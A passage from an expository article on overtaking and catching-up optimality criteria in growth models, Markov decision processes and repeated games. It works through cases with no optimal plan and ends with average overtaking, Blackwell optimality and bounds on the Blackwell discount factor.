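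Fabbri, Faggian and Freni (2016) confirmed the suspicion for growth models in *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time*. Their economy has two capital goods, one consumption good and a unique golden rule with consumption of 2/9. Paths that start near the golden rule can cycle around it forever, with consumption alternately above and below 2/9. These cycles are optimal if the discount rate is positive but small. If the discount rate is zero, no path that starts at or near the golden rule is catching-up optimal, including the path that stays there. Fabbri and colleagues could list only four earlier published examples of non-existence, although one of them, Brock's, arises in a very simple linear model.

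Even where the turnpike argument succeeds, it depends on counting periods in calendar order. Von Weizsäcker proved this for a one-good economy with a growing population, and the square-root economy also shows it. From a capital of 1/4, keeping capital there is the only catching-up optimal plan. If capital instead alternates between 0.25 and 0.16, consumption alternates between 0.34 and 0.15. Compared with the steady state, utility is 0.31 higher in one period and 0.51 lower in the next, a loss of 0.20 every two periods. But if two high-consumption periods are counted for every low-consumption one, the alternating plan gains 0.10 every three periods. The steady state is therefore not better in every order, and under von Weizsäcker's strict rule this economy has no optimal plan.

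### Gale's cake problem

In Gale's best-known example of non-existence, there is no production, and a cake of size 1 has to last for ever. A plan is a sequence of non-negative portions c₁, c₂, c₃, … that add up to at most 1. Each portion c gives utility u(c), where u is increasing and strictly concave.

Suppose a plan has two unequal portions a and b in neighbouring periods. Replace each with their average. Strict concavity makes the gain,

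2u((a + b)/2) − u(a) − u(b),

positive. Nothing else in the plan changes, so from the later of the two periods onwards the new plan leads by exactly this amount for ever. For example, take u(c) = √c and the plan of eating half of the remaining cake each time, which gives portions of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Replacing the first two portions with 3/8 and 3/8 gives a permanent lead of about 0.018.

A weakly maximal plan can't have an alternative with a permanent lead, so all its portions must be equal. Equal positive portions eventually use up the cake; portions of 0.001, for example, last only 1,000 periods. So all the portions must be zero, but then eating the whole cake in the first period gives a permanent lead. No plan is therefore weakly maximal, let alone catching-up optimal.

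An optimal plan can fail to exist even when the ordinary sum ranks every plan, so comparing running totals does not cause the problem. With u(c) = c/(1 + c), every plan has a finite total utility. Eating n equal portions gives a total of n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows. No plan reaches 1, because u(c) is less than c for every positive portion and the portions add up to at most 1. As with the blackmailer, no plan attains the least upper bound. With u(c) = √c, n equal portions give a total of √n, so the totals have no upper bound. Both examples depend on strict concavity. If u(c) = c, every plan that finishes the cake is equally good and catching-up optimal.

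The turnpike argument fails here because the cake problem has many optimal steady states, one for each amount of cake that could be stored uneaten. With u(c) = c/(1 + c) again, the price of cake is 1 and the value loss from a portion c is c²/(1 + c). Never eating has the smallest possible total loss, zero. But it leaves the whole cake in storage, while other plans leave little or none, so the capital terms no longer cancel, and never eating is the worst plan despite having the least loss. Gale notes that an optimal plan would exist if utility also depended on the amount stored and were strictly concave in the amounts eaten and stored together.

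The problem has a solution with discounting, but the optimal portions shrink to zero as the discount factor rises to 1, as the blackmailer's demands do. With u(c) = √c, the first portion is about 0.02 at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 0.002 at 0.999.

### Limits of finite-horizon plans

A natural way to look for an infinite plan is to solve the problem for T periods, let T grow, and take the limit of the solution at each date. This works in the square-root economy with logarithmic utility. The best finite plan saves nothing in the last period, 1/3 of output in the period before, then 3/7, 7/15 and 15/31 going further back. With ten periods still to come, the share is within 0.0003 of a half. As T grows, the final run-down of capital moves further into the future, and the share saved at any given date approaches one half, as in the catching-up optimal plan.

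The T-period plan has the higher running total at date T. If the economy starts at the steady state and T is large, the plan's lead over staying there is about 0.8 units. The plan gets this lead by consuming all the capital, which leaves nothing to consume afterwards. Each finite plan leads only around its own final date, and no single infinite plan can keep this lead.

In both the cake problem and Gale's doubling economy, by contrast, the best finite plans converge to the worst available plan. The best way to eat the cake over T periods is to eat 1/T of it in each. As T grows, the portion at every date tends to zero, so the limit is to eat nothing. In Gale's economy, the best finite plan is to invest everything until the last period, so in the limit nothing is ever consumed.

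Brock's linear economy falls between these cases. From a capital of 1.5, the best plan for any finite number of periods stays at the steady state until the last period and then puts all the capital into the activity that yields utility. As the number of periods grows, these plans converge to staying at the steady state forever. This limit is weakly maximal, but it doesn't catch up with the plan that alternates between doubling and halving. Convergence of the finite solutions therefore doesn't guarantee that the limit catches up with every other plan, even when the limit is weakly maximal.

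Cai and Nitta prove that the limit is optimal in a one-good growth model if two further conditions hold. They compare plans by the ratio of their running totals instead of the difference, which is a less demanding test when the totals are infinite. For example, the running total of (0, 1, 1, 1, …) stays 1 below that of (1, 1, 1, …), but the ratio of the two totals is 0.999 after 1,000 periods and tends to 1.

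Ratios have another weakness, which von Weizsäcker pointed out in response to a 1964 proposal. A constant utility of 2 has twice the running total of a constant utility of 1. Subtracting 3 from both utilities should not affect the choice between them, but it makes both totals negative and changes their ratio to 1/2, so the better stream appears worse. Cai and Nitta handle this by treating positive and negative utilities as separate cases, but comparing differences avoids the problem altogether.

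Schochetman and Smith replace concavity with a condition on how easily one plan can switch to another's path. They call a plan efficient if, at every date, no other plan has reached the same state at lower cost. Efficient plans exist under mild conditions, for instance when the possible states are discrete, and every weakly maximal plan is efficient. Suppose a plan can always join any other plan's path within some fixed number of periods, and the highest possible cost per period falls to zero over time. Joining another path then costs almost nothing at late dates, so every efficient plan is catching-up optimal, even if total costs are infinite. If costs per period stay bounded but don't fall to zero, the same argument shows only that efficient plans achieve the lowest long-run average cost.

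When switching is impossible, efficiency may guarantee nothing. One of their examples amounts to a machine that its owner can improve at a cost of 1 per period. The owner can stop at any time but can never resume, and after k improvements the machine costs 1/(k + 1) per period for ever. Stopping after 99 improvements has a lower total cost than stopping after 9 once 999 periods have passed, and making one more improvement before stopping always lowers the total cost eventually. Improving for ever costs 1 in every period, the same as never improving. Every plan is efficient, because each state has only one path leading to it, but none is weakly maximal.

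## Overtaking in Markov decision processes and repeated games

Unlike a plan in the growth models, which determines every later reward, a policy in a Markov decision process determines only the probabilities of later rewards, so each policy has many possible reward streams. One way to compare two policies is by their expected running totals. Another is to compare the totals they actually produce and prefer a policy whose total is certain to end up higher.

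### Expected totals and realised totals

These two comparisons can disagree completely. Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan (2017), in *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems*, describe an agent that can either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or take a fair gamble that pays 1 or −1. Suppose it gambles until its winnings reach 1 and then stops for ever. The winnings follow a symmetric random walk, which eventually reaches every whole number with probability 1, so the agent is certain to end up 1 ahead of an agent that never gambles. By realised totals, a target of 2 is likewise certain to beat a target of 1, a target of 3 is certain to beat a target of 2, and so on.

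All these policies tie on expected total, which is 0 at every date because each gamble is fair. After 100 gambles, an agent with a target of 1 still has an 8% chance of not having reached it. In those cases it is down by about 11.6 on average, which cancels out the gain of 1 in the other 92%. With more gambles, the chance of failure shrinks towards zero, but the average loss in the failures grows enough to keep the expected total at 0.

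Realised totals can also fail to rank two actions that expected totals do rank. Suppose one action leads with equal chances to 2 or −1 per step forever, and another leads with equal chances to 1 or −1 per step forever. The first has the higher expected reward per step, 0.5 against 0. But the first might yield −1 while the second yields 1, so neither is certain to have the higher total.

Leizarowitz (1996), in *Overtaking and Almost-Sure Optimality for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, applied the overtaking criterion in both ways. The method starts from an optimality equation for the long-run average. With finitely many states, and written for rewards rather than costs, the equation is

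λ + h(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ].

The unknowns are the best average reward per step, λ, and a relative value h(s) for each state, which measures how much better that state is than another. Leizarowitz used solutions of such an equation to establish and characterise optimal policies, and also derived sufficient conditions and necessary conditions for a policy to be optimal by expected totals when the state space is finite.

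The equation does the same job as the price of capital in Gale's growth model. If the loss of an action is the amount by which it falls short of the maximum, then adding up the rewards over T steps gives

expected running total = λT + h(starting state) − expected h(current state) − expected total loss.

A policy whose losses add up to infinity falls behind without limit. The ranking of policies with finite total loss depends on that loss and on the expected relative value of the current state. In Gale's model, strict concavity makes the corresponding capital terms converge. The definition of a decision process does not guarantee that the expected relative values converge, and when they don't, there may be no catching-up optimal policy. From here on, comparisons in decision processes use expected totals.

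### A three-state process with no best policy

The alternating example that Jonsson adapts from Denardo and Miller has a starting state and two others, which we can call low and high. From low, the process moves to high and pays 0. From high, it moves to low and pays 2. The agent's only real choice comes at the start, where the first action pays 2 and leads to low, and the second pays c and leads to high. The two streams are

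u = (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) and v = (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …).

The running total of u minus that of v is 2 − c at odd dates and −c at even dates. If c is 0 or less, this difference is never negative, so the first action is catching-up optimal; if c is 2 or more, it is never positive, so the second action is. If c is strictly between 0 and 2, the difference changes sign at every step, so neither action catches up with the other. Randomizing between them doesn't produce a catching-up optimal policy either, because the difference between any two mixtures is a multiple of the same alternating sequence.

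The average reward λ is 1, and being in high is worth 1 more than being in low. The difference between the two policies' totals is (1 − c) plus or minus 1. The constant 1 − c comes from the losses, and the alternating term comes from the current states, because the two policies are always in opposite ones. The alternating term never dies out, so the difference keeps changing sign whenever 1 − c lies between −1 and 1. Averaging the running totals removes this term and leaves 1 − c.

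The lack of a best policy might be due to the process being periodic, meaning that it keeps a fixed rhythm for ever. Suppose that in low and high it stays where it is with probability 0.1 at each step, and that the rewards are still 0 in low and 2 in high. The effect of the starting choice on the current state then fades, and the difference between the running totals converges to 8/9 − c. The first action is catching-up optimal if c is at most 8/9, and the second if c is at least 8/9, so a best policy exists for every c.

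### No best policy in aperiodic processes

Even an aperiodic decision process may have no overtaking optimal policy, because the agent may be able to create periodic behaviour through its choices. Brown (1965), in *On the Iterative Method of Dynamic Programming*, studied finite decision processes in which the agent wants the highest expected total reward for every number of remaining steps. Brown's example has only one optimal policy, which alternates between two decision rules according to how many steps remain. According to Nowak and Vega-Amaya (1999), in *A counterexample on overtaking optimality*, this example is aperiodic and has no overtaking optimal policy, stationary or otherwise, although it does have a best policy among the stationary ones.

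A process with all these properties needs only three states: left, middle and right. The agent starts in the middle. From the left, it moves to the middle or the right with equal probability, and from the right, it moves to the left or the middle with equal probability. In the middle, it chooses to head left or right, then either moves to the state on that side or stays put, again with equal probability. The agent gains 1 whenever it enters the right state and loses 1 whenever it leaves, so its expected running total equals its current probability of being on the right.

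Every stationary policy leaves some chance of staying in the middle, so none produces a periodic pattern. The best stationary policy is always to head right, which gives a running total that tends to 1/3. If the agent instead heads right on odd dates and left on even ones, its running totals are 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0, …. Starting with left gives 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2, …. A catching-up optimal policy would have to keep up with both, so its chance of being on the right would have to be close to 1/2 at every late date. This is impossible, because the agent can have a 1/2 chance of being there tomorrow only if it is certain not to be there today.

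With a fixed number of steps to go, the agent should go right on the last step, left on the one before, and keep alternating back to the first, which is the pattern Brown found. The correct choice depends on how far away the last step is, and an agent that never stops has no last step.

Stationary policies ignore the pattern, but Brown also proved that in every finite process, one of them stays within a fixed amount of the best possible total, however many steps there are. In the three-position example, always heading right ends up only 1/6 below the best total for a long horizon.

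Nowak and Vega-Amaya went further and constructed an aperiodic process in which no policy is strongly overtaking optimal, even among the stationary ones. Their chain is also geometrically ergodic, meaning that it approaches its long-run behaviour at an exponential rate. Strong overtaking optimality requires a policy to be level with or ahead of each of the others at every date from some point on. This can fail even if there are finitely many states and actions and every stationary policy produces a geometrically ergodic chain. Under those conditions, the difference between the totals of any two stationary policies still converges, and some stationary policy catches up with all the others.

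The modified alternating process with c exactly 8/9 is an example. The differences between the running totals are about 1.11, −0.89, 0.71, −0.57, and so on. They shrink towards zero, so each action catches up with the other, but the action with the larger total changes at every step. This kind of failure is much less serious than Brown's, because the differences vanish in the limit.

The trouble in Brown's case looks like a gap in the ranking. A criterion that gives every stream a number makes every pair of streams comparable, but this does not guarantee an optimal policy. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026) study such criteria, each of which averages the rewards using a "diffuse charge", a set of weights on the dates that add up to 1 although each single date has weight zero. Earlier work by Neyman implies that every finite decision process has an optimal policy if the charge also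 respects the time value of money, which roughly means that receiving the same rewards sooner is never worse. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues construct a counterexample with no optimal policy when the charge does not meet that condition.

### Not being beaten on every long horizon

Sporadic overtaking optimality is a slightly stricter version of weak maximality. It requires that no alternative has a strictly higher expected total at every date from some point on, even by a margin that shrinks towards zero.

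Flesch and colleagues proved that a stationary policy of this kind always exists in a finite process without randomness, if the agent doesn't randomise either. Every Blackwell optimal policy, one that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1, qualifies. In such a process, a stationary policy follows a path through the states until it reaches a loop, then repeats the loop for ever. One way to find an unbeaten policy is to choose the loop with the highest average reward and then the path that collects the most reward on the way there.

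Some policies that seem inferior pass the test. Suppose an agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or make a round trip with a reward of 1 on the way out and −1 on the way back. Always making the trip gives running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, …, while staying put always gives 0. The totals are equal at every even date, so staying put is unbeaten, even though it is never ahead. Always making the trip is the only Blackwell optimal policy.

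A single random transition can make the existence result fail. In another example from Flesch and colleagues, an agent can take a loan of 1 once, at any time it chooses. At each step after that, there is a 50% chance that the lender calls in the loan, which costs the agent 1. Once the agent has borrowed, its expected running total is the probability that it has not yet repaid, which halves at every step. Borrowing one step later doubles the expected total at every later date, because the lender has had one fewer chance to call in the loan. Borrowing at any given date is therefore worse than borrowing one step later, and never borrowing, which gives a total of 0, is worse than borrowing at any date.

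Méder, Flesch and Peeters (2012) conjectured in *Optimal choice for finite and infinite horizons* that an unbeaten policy always exists when rewards are discounted. A version of the loan example disproves this as well. In it, Flesch and colleagues set the repayment so that borrowing has a discounted value of exactly zero, yet delay still improves the total at every sufficiently late finite horizon.

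A patient agent seems to have little reason to worry about this example. All the expected totals tend to zero, so each policy catches up with every other and is therefore catching-up optimal. The strict comparison yields no winner only because it counts leads that halve at every step. In Brown's case, by contrast, the agent gives up a fixed amount at infinitely many dates whatever it does.

### Reaching or avoiding a state

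Sometimes the agent only cares about reaching a state, such as a goal, or avoiding one, such as a breakdown. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019) apply the overtaking idea to such problems in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*. One policy overtakes another if, for every sufficiently long deadline, it has a strictly higher chance of reaching the target by then. This distinguishes policies that are equal over an infinite horizon because they all reach the target eventually. When the agent wants to avoid a state, the better policy is the one with a strictly lower chance of reaching it by each such deadline.

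In one of their examples, the first action gives an 11% chance of reaching the target at every attempt. The second gives a 50% chance at the first attempt and 10% at each later one. Both succeed eventually with probability 1. After ten attempts, the second action has succeeded with probability 81% and the first with 69%. But each later attempt multiplies the probability of not yet having succeeded by 0.89 under the first action and by 0.9 under the second, so the first is more likely to have succeeded from attempt 53 on and is therefore overtaking optimal.

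This late lead is so small that the verdict looks strange. It never exceeds about 0.0001, because both policies have a 99.8% chance of having succeeded by attempt 53. The second action needs 6 attempts on average, compared with about 9.1 for the first. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that discounting also favours the second action here when the discount factor is close to 1.

If the agent earns 1 for every period after it reaches the target, the ordinary catching-up rule agrees with discounting. The second action's running total settles about 3.1 ahead, which is the difference between the average waiting times. The reachability version compares only the chance of success by each deadline and doesn't add up the benefits of arriving early. It suits someone who cares only about meeting a single distant deadline of unknown date.

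The existence results resemble those for sporadic overtaking. If each action can lead to at most one state other than the target, there is a stationary deterministic policy that no other deterministic policy overtakes. In the proof, the probability of not yet having reached the target is a product with one factor per step, so its negative logarithm is a sum, and the earlier theorem about paths and loops applies to that sum.

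If the transition probabilities are drawn at random from a distribution with a density, exact ties have probability zero, and one deterministic stationary policy overtakes every other stationary policy. The comparison then depends on which policy makes the chance of failure shrink faster, as with 0.89 and 0.9 above.

In specially constructed cases, there may be no overtaking optimal policy once the agent can randomise. In one such case, the agent has an action it can take only once. The action improves its chance of having reached the target for a single period but makes no difference later. An agent that randomises over when to take this action always has some chance of being in the favourable period. Shifting a little of the probability to later dates improves its chances at every late deadline, and it can always shift a little more.

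### Repeated games

With several players, each one's best policy depends on what the others do, and how players value infinite streams affects which agreements can last. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose every round whether to cooperate. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns 0 and the other earns 4. If they play only one round, neither cooperates.

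Suppose two players repeat the game for ever and judge streams by average payoff. A player who cheats once and then returns to cooperation receives 4, 3, 3, 3, … instead of 3, 3, 3, 3, …. The average is 3 either way, so the player is indifferent. Under overtaking, the extra unit keeps the player's total payoff ahead by 1 at every date, so the player prefers to cheat unless the other player responds. One round without cooperation is enough to deter cheating, because the player then receives 4, 1, 3, 3, …, and the total is ahead by 1 after the first round but behind by 1 from the second round on.

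Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in supergames with the overtaking criterion*, studied infinitely repeated games under this rule, including equilibria whose outcome is the same in every round. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. With average payoffs, an agreement can be an equilibrium if the others can hold a cheat's later payoffs down to the level of the agreement. With overtaking, the punishment must also take back at least as much as the cheat gained. Suppose a player earns 1 per round under an agreement, can grab 2 once, and afterwards still gets 1 per round however hard the others try. That player keeps the extra unit for ever, so cheating is worthwhile under overtaking even though it leaves the average unchanged.

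Overtaking also makes threats harder to carry out. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy at any point in the game, even after moves that no player makes in equilibrium, so players must be willing to carry out their punishments. A punishment that lasts 1,000 rounds does not change the punisher's long-run average payoff, but any losses in those rounds matter under overtaking, so the punisher needs a later gain to offset them.

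Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, replace the infinite game with one that has a "huge" number of rounds, including a last one. They use a non-standard set theory in which some whole numbers are too large to reach by counting and people cannot tell one huge total from another. They aim to explain why players in long games often cooperate more than standard theory predicts.

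One of their cases is the centipede game. In each round, the first player can stop the game, and both get nothing for that round. If the first player continues, the second can either stop, in which case the second gains 3 and the first loses 1, or continue, in which case both gain 2. In a game with five rounds, both would get 10 by continuing to the end. But the second player would do better to stop in the last round, so the first player would stop just before that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The first player therefore stops immediately and both get nothing.

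If the number of rounds τ is huge and the players add up their payoffs, the second player compares 2τ with 2τ + 1. Sakahara and Sato treat these totals as equal, so continuing to the end becomes a subgame perfect equilibrium. Overtaking subtracts one stream from the other round by round and then adds up the differences, so the extra 1 still counts however large the totals are. They prove that if the one-round game has a unique subgame perfect equilibrium, and the rounds fit together in a certain way, then under overtaking the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the huge game is to repeat that equilibrium, so the first player stops at once, as in the short game.

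When payoffs are simply added, whether cooperation can be an equilibrium depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. Sakahara and Sato subtract 4 from every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma above, which doesn't change what either player prefers in a single round. Permanent cooperation now totals minus infinity instead of plus infinity, a player can do better by cheating, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears. Comparing differences between reward streams avoids both this problem and von Weizsäcker's objection to ratios.

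Sakahara and Sato attribute the loss of cooperation to a criterion under which even tiny losses count. But the last round matters just as much, because the reasoning that makes the first player stop begins there and works backwards. Rubinstein's games have no last round. In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, players count every unit of payoff equally and can still cooperate for ever.

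## Averaging the running totals and letting the discount factor approach one

The catching-up rule can fail even in a small decision process, because the gap between two running totals can swing back and forth forever. Averaging the gap over time smooths out the swings, and so does discounting slightly and then letting the discount factor rise to 1. When there are finitely many states and actions, either method always yields a best policy.

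### Average reward and its defect

The most studied criterion for undiscounted decision processes averages the rewards themselves. A policy's average reward is the limit, as T goes to infinity, of its running total through date T divided by T. In a finite process every stationary policy has an average reward, and some stationary policy has the highest.

However, dividing by T makes any finite gain or loss vanish as T grows. An agent that earns nothing for a million steps and 1 per step after that has an average reward of 1, the same as an agent that earns 1 from the start, so both can be optimal. In the alternating three-state process, where the first action leads to the stream (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and the second to (c, 2, 0, 2, …), both streams average 1. As Jonsson points out, the first action is therefore average-optimal however large c is. Even a gain that grows without bound can vanish if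 it grows slowly enough. An agent that gets an extra 1 at dates 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is 1,000 units ahead after a million steps, but its average is only 0.001 higher, and the difference tends to zero.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that average reward can also jump when a policy changes very slightly. Suppose an agent is in a state that gives a reward of 0 and can move permanently to one that gives a reward of 1. Its average reward is 0 if it never moves, but 1 if it moves with a probability of one in a million at each step, the same as if it moved at once.

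### Averaging the running totals

Average overtaking keeps finite gains by averaging one level up. Let D(T) again be the running total of stream u up to date T minus that of stream v. Then u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of

(D(1) + D(2) + … + D(T)) / T

is at least zero. Jonsson credits the criterion to Arthur Veinott, who introduced it in 1966. A permanent lead of 1 now counts as 1, because D(T) equals 1 at every late date and so its average tends to 1.

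In the alternating process, D(T) is 2 − c at odd dates and −c at even dates. Its average is 1 − c at every even date and 1 − c + 1/T at every odd date, so the average tends to 1 − c. The first action is better if c is below 1, the second if c is above 1, and the two tie if c is 1.

The same averaging gives an optimal policy for the left, middle and right process, which has no catching-up optimal policy. The running total equals the agent's chance of being on the right. This chance tends to 1/3 if the agent always heads right, but averages only 1/4 if it switches direction at every step. No policy can keep the agent on the right more than a third of the time in the long run, so always heading right is average overtaking optimal.

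Averaging can also make two streams equal when the catching-up rule ranks one above the other. Suppose u's running total exceeds v's by 1 at dates 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and equals it at all other dates. Then u catches up with v, but v does not catch up with u, because v's total keeps falling 1 short. These dates become so rare that the average difference tends to zero, so average overtaking ranks the streams as equal.

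### Discounting first and taking the limit afterwards

The other method starts from discounted values, which exist for every stream of bounded rewards. Under 1-optimality, stream u is at least as good as stream v if the difference between their discounted values, u's minus v's, has a lower limit of at least zero as the discount factor γ rises to 1. The criterion goes back to a 1962 paper by the mathematician David Blackwell and is also called 0-discount or bias optimality.

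In the alternating process, the rewards of the first stream minus those of the second are 2 − c, −2, 2, −2, …. The discounted difference is

2 − 2γ + 2γ² − … − c = 2/(1 + γ) − c,

which tends to 1 − c, the same number that averaging gives.

Blackwell's paper also contains a stricter criterion, Blackwell optimality, which requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. With c = 1.2, the discounted difference is positive when γ is below 2/3 and negative when γ is above it, so the first action is best for an impatient agent and the second is Blackwell optimal. With c = 1, the difference is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is positive for every γ below 1 but shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The first action is therefore the only Blackwell optimal one, although 1-optimality ranks the two as equal.

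| Criterion | c = 0.8 | c = 1 | c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | tie | tie | tie |
| Catching-up | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |
| Average overtaking and 1-optimality | first action | tie | second action |
| Blackwell optimality | first action | first action | second action |

It is debatable whether a patient agent should want that last tie broken. Blackwell optimality breaks it in favour of earlier rewards. It also ranks (1, 0, 0, …) strictly above (0, 1, 0, …), since the first is worth 1 and the second only γ, so it is still slightly impatient, which the agent was not supposed to be. 1-optimality treats those two streams as equal.

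### Why a Blackwell optimal policy exists

Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the standard proof for finite processes. For any fixed discount factor below 1, some stationary deterministic policy is best among all policies, so it is enough to compare the finitely many policies of this kind.

The discounted values of a stationary policy with transition probabilities P and expected rewards r satisfy V = r + γPV, which is one linear equation for each state. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving linear equations, gives each value as a ratio of polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is then also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. The policies' ranking in that state can therefore change only finitely many times as γ rises. In the alternating process the difference is (2 − c − cγ)/(1 + γ), whose numerator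 is zero for at most one value of γ.

With finitely many policies and states, there is a discount factor below 1 above which no two policies change rank in any state. A policy that is optimal at some discount factor above that point stays optimal as the factor rises toward 1. Equivalently, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes, the range of discount factors splits into finitely many segments, each with an optimal stationary policy. The policy for the last segment is Blackwell optimal. It is also 1-optimal, because no alternative has a higher discounted value when γ is close to 1.

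The proof can fail if there are infinitely many actions, because the discount factors at which the ranking of policies changes can then get arbitrarily close to 1. For example, the blackmailer's best demand keeps falling as γ rises, so no demand is Blackwell optimal. No demand is 1-optimal either, since halving it always raises the limiting value. If the blackmailer could demand only multiples of 0.01, then 0.01 would be the best demand at every discount factor above about 0.9998.

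### Average reward, bias and the ladder of criteria

A stationary policy's discounted value in a finite process has a useful expansion when γ is close to 1:

V = g/(1 − γ) + h + h₁(1 − γ) + h₂(1 − γ)² + …

The first coefficient, g, is the policy's average reward. The second, h, is its bias, the difference between the policy's total reward and what that total would have been if the policy had earned its average reward at every step. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines the optimal bias in the same way, as the limit, as γ approaches one, of the optimal discounted value minus the best average reward divided by 1 − γ.

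For the two actions in the alternating process, the first coefficients are as follows.

| | Average reward g | Bias h | Next coefficient h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Second action | 1 | c − 1/2 | −1/4 |

As γ approaches 1, each term becomes negligible compared with the one before it, so the first coefficient on which two policies differ determines which is better. The average rewards are equal here. The biases differ by 1 − c, which determines the better action unless c is 1. If c is 1, the first action is better by 1/2 in the next coefficient.

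Comparing one coefficient after another gives a sequence of criteria, which Veinott introduced in 1969 as d-sensitive optimality. A policy is d-sensitive optimal if, against every alternative, the difference in discounted values divided by (1 − γ)^d has a lower limit of at least zero as γ approaches one. Setting d = −1 gives the average-reward criterion, d = 0 gives 1-optimality, and each further increase of one in d adds another coefficient to the comparison. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) describes the d = 0 criterion as a way to choose among policies with the same average reward by comparing what they earn before reaching their long-run behavior.

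Blackwell optimal policies are those that pass at every level d, but an agent only has to check finitely many levels. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) recall in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* that d = n − 2 is enough in a process with n states. For three states this means d = 1, and the alternating process with c = 1 does need that level. They also prove that a much lower level is enough in large processes without randomness. For rewards of a fixed size, this level grows only in proportion to the square root of n.

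### When averaging and discounting disagree

Jonsson credits Steven Lippman with showing in 1969 that average overtaking and 1-optimality agree in finite processes. In general, every average overtaking optimal policy is 1-optimal, but a 1-optimal policy may not be average overtaking optimal.

A Blackwell optimal policy is not always average-optimal. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, constructed a counterexample with countably many states, finitely many actions and bounded rewards, and gave conditions that rule out such cases.

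A single choice between two streams shows how it can happen. One pays 0.47 at every step. The other pays 1 at date 1, 0 at the next two dates, 1 at the next four, 0 at the next eight, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The example needs infinitely many states because the state must include the date.

The block stream's running average never converges, because it falls to 1/3 at the end of each block of zeros and rises to about 2/3 at the end of each block of ones. Its discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ, however, stays within about 0.003 of 1/2 when γ is close to 1. The running average gives full weight to every reward up to date T and none to later ones, so it depends heavily on where T falls within a block. Discount weights decline gradually, so the discounted value averages over several blocks.

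Choosing the block stream is therefore Blackwell optimal, since 0.497 is more than 0.47. Someone who judges a stream by the lower limit of its average reward would choose the steady 0.47, because the block stream's average keeps falling to 1/3. Neither stream is average overtaking optimal, because the average lead in running totals swings between ever larger positive and negative values.

None of the three criteria is obviously right here. The block stream is sometimes far ahead and sometimes far behind, at dates that are increasingly far apart. Discounting produces an answer only because of the particular way its weights decline over time.

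### How close to 1 is close enough?

In a finite process, someone who knew the threshold could find a Blackwell optimal policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem with any discount factor above it. The existence proof shows that there is a threshold below 1 but not where it is.

Grand-Clément and Petrik call the threshold above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal the Blackwell discount factor. They remark that earlier papers often confused it with the point from which one particular policy stays optimal. The two differ in their example, where three actions lead to short streams followed by zeros. The first pays 1 immediately. The second pays 0, 6 and −8, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ². The third pays 0, 8/3 and −16/9. The first action is worth less than the second when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and is optimal at every discount factor from 1/2 up. But at exactly 3/4 the third action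 is also worth 1, so someone who solves the problem there might pick it, although its undiscounted total is only 8/9. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4 rather than 1/2.

Testing a range of discount factors doesn't reliably reveal the threshold either. Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that the ranking of two policies can reverse at each discount factor in any chosen set, given enough states. With six states, for instance, it can reverse at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A policy that is optimal at every discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 could still be suboptimal at 0.999.

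The number of states alone does not limit the threshold. In the alternating process, the threshold is 2/c − 1 for c between 1 and 2, which gives 2/3 for c = 1.2, about 0.98 for c = 1.01 and about 0.998 for c = 1.001. At c = 1, the other action is best at every discount factor below 1. Any general bound must therefore also depend on how finely the rewards and probabilities can vary.

As far as Allamigeon and colleagues know, Andersson and Miltersen were the first to derive such a bound from the roots of polynomials, in 2009, for a class of games that includes ordinary finite decision processes. Grand-Clément and Petrik used a related method for decision processes. The discount factors at which two policies swap rank are roots of a polynomial that also has a root at 1. Number theory limits how close two different roots can be, given the polynomial's degree and the size of its whole-number coefficients.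 The resulting bound is extremely loose. In the alternating process with c = 1.2, multiplying the rewards by 5 makes them whole numbers without changing the threshold. The bound then guarantees only that the threshold is at least about 4 × 10⁻²² below 1.

In *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) improved the bound and gave the first bounds for levels of the ladder above average reward. Their results also cover games in which two opponents control different states. Allamigeon and colleagues later found that one of the methods relied on a number-theoretic result whose published statement lacked a necessary condition, and they fixed the problem.

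Allamigeon and colleagues also obtained a much stronger bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. Suppose there are n states, the rewards are whole numbers of size at most W, and every transition probability is a multiple of 1/M. Then the threshold γ* satisfies

γ*/(1 − γ*) ≤ 4 W M^(n−1) B,

where B is the largest number in row n + 1 of Pascal's triangle. For the rescaled alternating process, n = 3, W = 10, M = 1 and B = 6, so the threshold is at most 240/241, or about 0.996. The true value is 2/3.

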